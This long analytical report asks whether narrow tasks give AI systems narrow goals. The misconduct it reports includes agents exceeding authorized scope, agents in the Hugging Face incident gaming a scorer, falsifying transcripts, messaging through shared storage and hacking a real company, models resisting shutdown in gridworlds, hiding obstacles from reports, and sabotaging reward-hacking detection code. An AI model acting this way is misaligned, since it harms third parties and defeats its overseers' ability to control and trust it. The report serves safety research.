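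| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Go straight through | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the robot would go straight through, because that earns 0.1 more. Once λ exceeds about 0.18, it goes round.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If taking control of all the other robots in the workshop raised the robot's two abilities to 17 and 15, the penalty would be 12, the same as for wrecking the machine. In the theorem on optimal policies, power is an average over many possible reward functions. The auxiliary goals are a small sample of such functions, so AUP in effect penalizes the agent for gaining or losing power, whatever its main goal is.

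### Compared with what?

The penalty depends on a baseline, the state of affairs with which the agent compares the results of its action. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, which is an obvious choice, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, such as clocks running and people moving about. The agent then has a reason to stop those changes. A penalty meant to limit the agent's influence would thus give it a very broad goal, to keep the world as it was.

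A second possible baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline can make an agent undo its own work. Turner and his co-authors imagine a robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase is destroyed. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

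AUP uses a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has saved the vase, leaving it alone incurs no penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and being off is worth 0. But disabling the switch on the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing on that step could still disable the switch on the next. To correct this, the agent can simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results at the end.

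These designs assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a driverless taxi that stops steering at full speed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, who proposed comparing an agent's performance with that expected from an agent that hands every decision to a human. That baseline might suit an assistant that drafts contracts, but not a taxi that has to swerve within a second. A rule requiring "low impact" would therefore have to name a baseline for each kind of work.

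### Results in simulated worlds

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny board games in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for saving a vase in the fifth. Each game had one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting the saved vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. If the agent caused that side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points, but the agent could not see the deduction. The researchers also randomly generated 30 auxiliary goals for the agent.

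| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
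| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It failed the off-switch test, as did the version of AUP that counts only losses, because avoiding shutdown takes no ability away from the agent. To pass, an agent had to leave the switch alone and never reach its goal, so the version of AUP that passed reversed the incentive that makes the coffee robot resist shutdown. However, that version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The version that learned by trial and error left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

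No agent finished the game when λ, the weight on the penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, was above 1. Reaching the goal square ended the game, and with it all ability to achieve those goals, so finishing incurred the full penalty and left a net reward of 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job, which reduces the risk of releasing an agent that is not cautious enough.

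The random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. The researchers took this as evidence that an action that spoils one goal usually spoils many others.

A year later, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from gridworlds, which have dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed the green cells, which did not affect its score. They used only one auxiliary goal, which software derived from images of the game.

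| Task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary learner's | Points, against an ordinary learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easiest version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

AUP helped on every task, but by very different amounts. The researchers also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty protected green cells better than AUP did on two of the still boards. On the board where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward, another example of the problem with using the starting state as a baseline.

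In these main comparisons the agents played on the same boards they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of boards grew. AUP could not prevent serious mistakes during training either. The strength of the penalty, λ, again mattered a lot. The researchers normally raised it to 0.1 over the course of training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

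### Impact penalties for language models

AUP is difficult to use outside games because calculating the quantity *Q* requires knowing the best an agent could do for each auxiliary goal from any situation, which is hard even on a grid. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments. These measures require a full view of the state of the world, which nobody has when an agent works on the internet.

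*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the formula to language models by replacing *Q* with ratings from several weaker models. These models rate each action the main model might take, and the penalty is the total difference between those ratings and their ratings of a cautious alternative. After each action, the method raises λ if the harm exceeded a chosen target and lowers it if not.

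They tested this in text adventure games in which human annotators had marked unethical choices. In one game, the share of actions with an avoidable violation fell from 21.5 percent without the penalty to 12.7 percent with it, while the average reward was 54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it. The games had no "do nothing" option, so the researchers used the choice with the fewest violations as the baseline. In a separate programming test, stricter targets for limiting harmful code left more problems unsolved.

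This version is practical because it penalizes changes in a reviewer's rating instead of changes in what the agent is able to do. AUP's penalty rises when an agent becomes more able to achieve other goals, even if nobody disapproves. Under the new version, an agent that quietly collected passwords would incur no penalty unless a reviewer recognized why that mattered. Overman and Bayati also caution that the method controls the rate of harm over many actions and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

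*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a more direct penalty. Language-model agents could do each other favours, some of which would harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised that harm, it fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent among favours designed as traps, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5. The researchers had to specify the harm in advance, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary. These results show that penalties can make language-model agents more careful, but not that anyone can yet measure such an agent's total impact.

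### A method for willing developers

McCluskey thought that a strong enough AUP penalty would stop a system from seeking more power than its designers intended. He thought an all-knowing authority could use it to keep AI systems focused, like tools, on a fairly narrow reading of the goals people gave them. He called it a great approach if all developers earnestly tried to apply it, but was unsure it had much value if developers were less responsible. He expected that a real regulator would mostly be guessing when it tried to measure attainable utility, and would have trouble detecting whether developers had applied the method as intended.

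The formula supports his point. Suppose a law required every system to use a λ of at least 0.67. The developer of the workshop robot could multiply the main reward by 100 and leave λ alone. Going straight through would then earn 99.6 and going round 89.97, so the robot would wreck the machine and still comply with the law. A regulator could try to set the size of the rewards too, but would also have to approve the auxiliary goals. If the developer chose only goals that needed neither the machine nor a clean floor, the penalty for damaging either would be close to zero.

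A developer who sincerely wants a cautious system has no reason to do any of this. They can try different settings, watch what the system does, and keep λ as high as the work allows. But the highest workable λ depends on how capable the system needs to be, and McCluskey thought a regulator could only guess at that too.

### Authorized scope

Companies that deploy AI agents mostly limit them through instructions, permissions and tool access. The owner of an inbox assistant might tell it to file this morning's messages and leave the rest. An administrator could give its account permission to move messages but not delete them. The developer could also leave out any tool for sending mail. The instruction works only if the model follows it, while the other two limits hold whatever the model does, if the software has no flaws that let the model get around them.

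None of these limits changes the assistant's goal. If it had acquired the goal of bringing in more clients, it would still have that goal without a tool for sending mail, and would have a reason to ask its owner for one. Authorized scope limits a system's conduct, which can make a system with a broad goal less dangerous, but it is not evidence that the goal is narrow.

Developers also watch for breaches. OpenAI's precautions for its GPT-6 Astra model include stricter isolation, monitoring of sessions where it uses tools, and controls to detect unauthorized behaviour, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

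Written limits leave the gap that AUP was meant to close, because nobody can list everything a system must not do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem during a cybersecurity exercise in 2026. Its agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the instructions said which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access to download tools, but nobody had told them what else they could or could not do with it. Some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI regards the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause.

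The goal in that exercise was about as narrow as winning a game of chess. AISI said "the agent kept searching for a way through" and described deceiving people as a by-product of pursuing the task, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Misconfigured tests also led some agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. A breach of authorized scope is therefore poor evidence of a broad goal.

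### How often agents exceed their scope

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI agents exceed their authorization. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 language models on 648 tasks, for a total of 25,207 attempts. An agent could complete each task within its permissions, but each task also offered a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The more capable models exceeded their authorization more often, with rates between 43 and 61 percent for those near the frontier. For 86 percent of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded without a breach, so those tasks did not force the agents to break the rules.

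*ScopeBench* (2026) examines the harder case in which there is no permitted way to complete the task. In its 30 security scenarios, the target always lies outside the stated boundary, so an agent that respects the boundary has to fail. Agents crossed it in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the model.

Researchers designed both sets of tasks to tempt agents, so the figures are not rates for everyday work, but they do show that an inspector can measure conduct. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a language model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had exceeded its authorization. A human annotator checked 100 runs without seeing the model's judgements and agreed with 97 percent of them. No comparable check exists for attainable utility.

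### GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. AISI had tested the model in a simulation before its release, without the OpenAI cyber classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, did so in 6.3 percent and zero percent of runs, respectively.

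AISI then tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on listed local systems. Help Net Security reports that the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack on other targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If an authorization can be extended during a task, someone has to decide who may extend it and what counts as approval.

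AISI's main caveat was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Because the classifiers were switched off, the figures describe the model itself, not the product that customers use.

OpenAI's own test had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July had prompted the company to build an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra model with advanced alignment and autonomous computing capabilities*.

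Both results may be correct, since the tests used different tasks and instructions. AISI observed that past incidents are a valuable guide to a model's behaviour, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown. A regulator who required models to pass one fixed test of scope could therefore approve a model that would fail a different test.

OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

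OpenAI has since released a successor, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the model's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including those of long agent tasks. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This would make it harder for an administrator who relies on the model's own reports, or on its behaviour in tests, to tell whether it had kept to its scope.

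## Why narrow tasks may not produce narrow goals

Time limits, impact penalties and permissions all start from a task that somebody has described, but a system can pursue a goal broader than that task. People can connect a model to memory and ordinary software, creating a system whose goal lasts longer than the goal of any of its parts. Training can also leave a model with a goal its developer did not intend, even if every training task was short and limited.

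### How memory extends a goal

McCluskey's concern about memory applies even to a single reply. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software feeds each token back in before the model produces the next. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 runs of the same mathematical function, connected only by the text so far. McCluskey pointed out that ChatGPT is valuable only because it can access the tokens it has already generated, and that this access amounts to a memory that could support longer-term goals.

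How long a goal lasts depends on what the surrounding software keeps. Suppose the owner of the inbox assistant is a consultant who hopes to win a contract from a client called Hartley. At first she pastes in a message from Hartley and asks for a polite reply. The assistant writes one, and the software keeps nothing, so the model will have no record of Hartley if she comes back tomorrow. The goal lies in her request and the model's trained tendency to do what people ask. It is narrow because it concerns one message and ends with the reply.

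Next she keeps the window open, mentions that she wants the contract, and asks for advice after each exchange with Hartley. The software sends the whole conversation to the model every time, so her remark affects the twentieth reply as much as the first. The goal is now in the transcript, but it is still fairly narrow because it concerns one client and she decides whether to take each step. However, the conversation has no fixed length, and the goal lasts until she closes the window.

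The developer then adds a file of notes that the assistant writes at the end of one conversation and reads at the start of the next. Some notes only record facts, such as Hartley's preference for phone calls, but a note such as "no answer on price, try again on Tuesday" records an unfinished task and carries the goal into next week. The goal would survive even if the developer replaced the model with a competitor's, because the new model would read the same file. Chen and colleagues note that information can also persist in the text a model takes in or in the model's parameters.

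An inspector who examined only the model would find no difference between the assistant with notes and the one without. The inspector could read the notes file, but the model rewrites it, and small changes can add up. "Try again on Tuesday" might become "keep trying until Hartley agrees", and later "get the Hartley contract". Chen and colleagues list quiet drift from the assigned goal among the common failures of agents on long tasks.

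Finally, the developer puts the model in a scaffold with tools for email, calendars and web searches. A timer starts it every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, with the standing instruction to keep the inbox in order and bring in more clients. Each run might last a few seconds, and the model's goal in each might cover only that run's work. But the instruction, the notes and the timer together keep the system pursuing new clients for as long as the owner pays for the service, so the system's goal is now broader in both time and reach.

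One way to locate a goal is to ask what someone would have to delete to stop the assistant from pursuing it. For the single reply, they would not have to delete anything. For the conversation, they would have to delete the transcript, and if the assistant stored notes, the notes file as well. With the scaffold, stopping the timer might not be enough, because the assistant could already have scheduled follow-up emails with another company's service.

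The consultant's assistant acquired a broad goal without any further training of the model. A regulator could find that goal fairly easily by reading the instruction, the notes and the timer settings, but a rule that applied only to the model would not cover it.

Similar software can turn a system with no goals into an agent. Suppose a model only predicts, and someone asks it which message to Hartley is most likely to lead to a signed contract. Software sends that message, adds Hartley's reply to the prompt and asks the model again. Bengio and colleagues warn that repeated queries can turn a non-agentic predictor into an agent in this way, so the design of their Scientist AI excludes persistent recurrence, in which outputs keep returning as inputs, either inside the model or through the outside world. A developer can follow that rule in its own product, but a customer with access to the predictor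 could write the loop in a few lines of code.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI turned many separate tasks into a shared project lasting several days, though nobody had written a scaffold for that purpose. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified vulnerability in its target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken in. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet and from other agents.

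But the agents shared a service called Artifactory, from which they could install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the problem began in training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but happened to leave a file on the service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

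In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate, by writing messages in directory names.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability.

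Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the intended break-in. To get around this check, they spent days trying to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own transcripts and discover how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so a calculated flag would have earned a perfect score.

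The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these efforts. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and later uploaded others designed to make the servers run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one part of the system to having administrative access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. METR estimates about 700 agents took part.

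The message board worked much like the assistant's file of notes. About ten hours after starting the board, one agent heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It sent the new agent its notes so that the research could continue, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The project could therefore outlast any single agent's run.

### What the agents were after

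In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. METR later concluded that their main motive was to understand the scorer. METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
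|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When choosing one main motive for each agent, the model labeled about 60 percent as mostly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent as mostly interested in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped. An agent might have looked for the record of an earlier attempt to find the answer, or to find clues about how the scorer had judged that attempt. The two accounts therefore differ less than they first appear to.

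OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls those actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be right. The task was to break into a program through a particular vulnerability, but many agents seem to have pursued a passing score by any means. That goal is different but no broader, since it concerns a single result in a single evaluation. Hacking a company was an instrumental goal that could help the agents before their own runs ended, so a short goal horizon gives little protection in such a case.

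Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain by a narrow goal of passing their own tests. To learn about the scorer, agents set up scripts that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. An agent that did this could gain nothing and might fail its task if the script malfunctioned. When others urged an agent with much of its budget left to end its run early to test such a script, it hesitated before concluding, "Sacrifice rational." Other agents agreed to disable their own target programs in experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly ruin their chances of passing.

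This could be evidence of a goal that covered other agents' results and extended beyond the agent's own run, but there are other explanations. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and the agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. Many of the volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because the calculated flag had appeared in their transcripts, so they would have seen little risk in volunteering. The agent that invented the reporting scripts removed its own shortly before submitting its work because the risk to its task seemed too high, as one would expect if its goal were narrow.

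Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the incident to answer the objection that software can only have the goals of its human operator. He points out that it was another AI agent, not a human, that gave hundreds of agents the goal of hacking the site. According to METR, most of them adopted this goal as a way to get a passing score. Still, a regulator who read only OpenAI's instructions to the agents would not have found the goal in them.

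The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such objections rarely limited what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

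METR's evidence has important weaknesses. The researchers could not run new tests on the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident is strong evidence that the work of agents with bounded tasks can combine into a much larger project, but weak evidence that any of the agents had a goal about the distant future.

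Some results of the project outlasted the agents' runs. On 19 July, agents using a different model found secret key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting stored messages may not remove all of a project's effects. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new message board had been trained while the earlier one existed. OpenAI had erased the old messages, but the model would have retained what it learned from training in that environment.

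### Learning a different goal

A model can also acquire the wrong goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would earn the same reward as one whose goal was to reach that end.

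When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play competently, avoiding obstacles and jumping over gaps. The failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. So even rare examples can help if they reward the two possible goals differently, but a developer has to think of the difference beforehand.

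In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, which were the only source of reward. Chests were plentiful during training and keys were scarce, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. They had apparently come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. Money and access to computers are useful for many tasks, so an agent that came to pursue them in the same way would have a broader goal than any task it was trained on.

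*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mistake that depended on episode length. An agent collected apples in a small grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so shields were valuable. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields long after the monsters had gone. Training on short episodes had not taught it to stop collecting shields after 25 steps, or to want them only while they were useful.

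These were small networks in simple games, and they probably had no explicit plan that could be called a final goal. "The agent wants keys" may just be a convenient summary of several habits. But the experiments show that correct rewards and good performance in training do not determine which goal a system learns or how far that goal extends.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith examines whether training could produce a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about outcomes after the training episode. He defines an episode as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. This period may be longer than the developer has in mind. In one case, population-based training favoured learners that cooperated for the sake of a later reward.

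One reason to expect broad goals is that training may do nothing to prevent them. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points in a game. It might value points only in the current game, or in all future games as well. If nothing done in one game can affect the next, the agent earns 10 points either way, so training does not favor the narrower goal. Limiting the goal to the current game adds a condition that the model might never learn.

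When the two goals conflict, training can select between them. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points now to leave itself a useful tool for the next game. An agent that values only the current game earns 10 points, while one that also values later games earns 8, so training weakens whatever led to the sacrifice. Developers could deliberately include many such choices. This would be a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for situations where a system goes wrong and train it on them.

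This may stop working once a model understands that it is in training. A model with a long-term goal might then take the 10 points because giving up 2 would cause training to change its goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. He therefore suggests doing adversarial training before the model understands that it is in training, and thinks training on tasks with shorter horizons might also reduce the risk.

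A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to proving theorems, because good performance would serve all of them equally well. Goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. This concerns Carlsmith because training might produce one of the many schemer-like goals by chance, or because installing one is an easy way to improve performance. But we can't tell from the number of possible goals how likely training is to produce them, and he warns that arguments based on that number can leave out how strongly training selects against a goal.

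Several things might make scheming less likely. A schemer has to work out how each task relates to its long-term plan, which takes reasoning that a model with a simpler motive could use for the task. Training changes a model in small steps, and there may be no path from an ordinary goal to a scheming one that improves performance at every step. Scheming might also fail as a strategy. Training could keep changing the model's goal despite its good behaviour, or the chance to gain power could come after the period the model's goal covers.

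In 2023, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a model would scheme if it was somewhat better than human, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation and had been trained by ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Scheming in his sense requires a goal that extends beyond the training episode, so his probability for such goals under the same conditions should be at least as high. The estimate is a personal judgement. It also assumes long training tasks, so it does not apply directly to a system trained only on short ones.

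### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments since 2025 have tested a related assumption, that training on one kind of task changes behaviour only on that kind of task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. None of the examples concerned politics, ethics or AI.

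The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. The version of the study in *Nature* (2026) reports rates of up to 50 percent in some cases.

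A model trained on secure code showed no such effect. A model trained on the same flawed code mostly did not show it either when the users in the training examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The flawed code therefore cannot be the whole cause, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered. Another model was trained on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have missed the problem.

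One explanation is that the training changes the sort of character the model imitates. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also reversed most of the effect. If this explanation is right, the model might have learned to sound like a villain without acquiring any plan of its own.

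A second explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) studied models trained to give bad medical advice and found that the bad behaviour could be confined to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The two explanations are compatible, since "be a careless or malicious adviser" may be simpler for a network to learn than "be one only about medicine".

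Betley and colleagues also tested whether the extra training had merely worn away the model's earlier safety training. They compared their model, which was trained on insecure code, with one trained to comply with harmful requests. Their model still refused many harmful requests, but it gave far more misaligned answers to harmless questions than the other model did.

The training examples in that study were artificial. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used programming tasks from the company's real training. They chose tasks in which a model could cheat, for example by ending a test program early so that it reported success, and told the model about such tricks beforehand. The model then learned to use them through reinforcement learning.

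As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests of other behaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to have better goals than it had. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

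Anthropic's researchers largely prevented the wider effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task where it could, but other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the computer security class, the same conduct had different effects depending on what it implied in context. Two models could therefore have the same tasks, rewards and rate of cheating, and still behave very differently elsewhere.

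Neither study measured the time horizon of a model's goals. A model that says AI should rule humanity may have no lasting goal to bring that about, and one that sabotages a file may be acting out a role for a single task. The results are evidence against the simpler claim that a developer can keep a model's dispositions narrow by training it only on narrow tasks. They do not show how often ordinary, honest training on a limited task would have similar effects.

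### Training for persistence

Developers also have a commercial reason to train models that keep working on long tasks. OpenAI's technical report says that the main model in the Hugging Face incident had been trained to be highly persistent and diligent, and to work well with other agents. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. One of the report's lessons is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

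An agent can be persistent without having a broad goal. One that tries a hundred ways to repair a program may have the same goal as one that gives up after three. The extra attempts may produce a better repair on an ordinary task, but if the task is impossible, every permitted method fails, and an agent that continues is increasingly likely to try a forbidden one. The agent that could not reach the spreadsheet files began this way in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when it tried to get through Artifactory to the internet.

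METR found that this model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent. These figures do not establish that persistence training was the cause. OpenAI withheld details of how many agents it had launched, so it is impossible to compare the share of each model's agents that joined in. The main model also differed from GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways, including its exposure to the earlier message board during training.

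A direct test would be to train two models identically, except that one gets extra training for persistence, and then give both the same mix of possible and impossible tasks. If the persistent model only worked longer within the rules, the extra training would have changed little besides its effort. If it more often sacrificed its own task for results that came after its run, the training would also have affected the scope of its goals.

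## How goal scope could be measured

When an agent gives up success on its task for a result that will come after its run, that is some evidence that its goal extends beyond the task. Evidence that a goal is narrow is harder to get, because an inspector would have to show that the system has no goal beyond the task. An agent that never makes such a sacrifice may have a narrow goal, but it may also have had no worthwhile opportunity, missed the one it had, or detected that someone was watching.

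Ordinary behaviour is little help in judging the scope of a system's goals, because systems with very different goals can do the same work in the same way. An inspector therefore has to create a situation in which systems with different goals would act differently, or examine the system's internal workings.

### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment of the first kind in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because a wider pipe would not change the rock. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers reacted differently.

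The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and choosing left 30 percent, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right. The test has four steps.

1. The experimenter lists the relevant variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule that determines each one.
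2. The experimenter changes one rule, holds the others fixed, and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, a mouse that wants cheese switches to choosing left.
3. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer reacts, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
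4. The experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice. If the mouse still reacts when the cheese moves, the reaction has some other cause and is not evidence of a goal.

The third step matters most for goal scope because it separates final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose an agent works hard to please a customer this week. The inspector then makes next year's contract independent of the customer's opinion, and the agent knows this. If the agent was pleasing the customer only to win that contract, it should lose interest, whereas an agent whose goal covers only this week would carry on.

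The result depends on which variables the inspector lists. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the list omits the agent's real goal, the test labels the listed causes of that goal as the goal. An inspector who forgot to list next year's contract would therefore conclude that the agent only wanted a happy customer. Such omissions make a broad goal look narrow, which is a more dangerous mistake for a regulator than the reverse.

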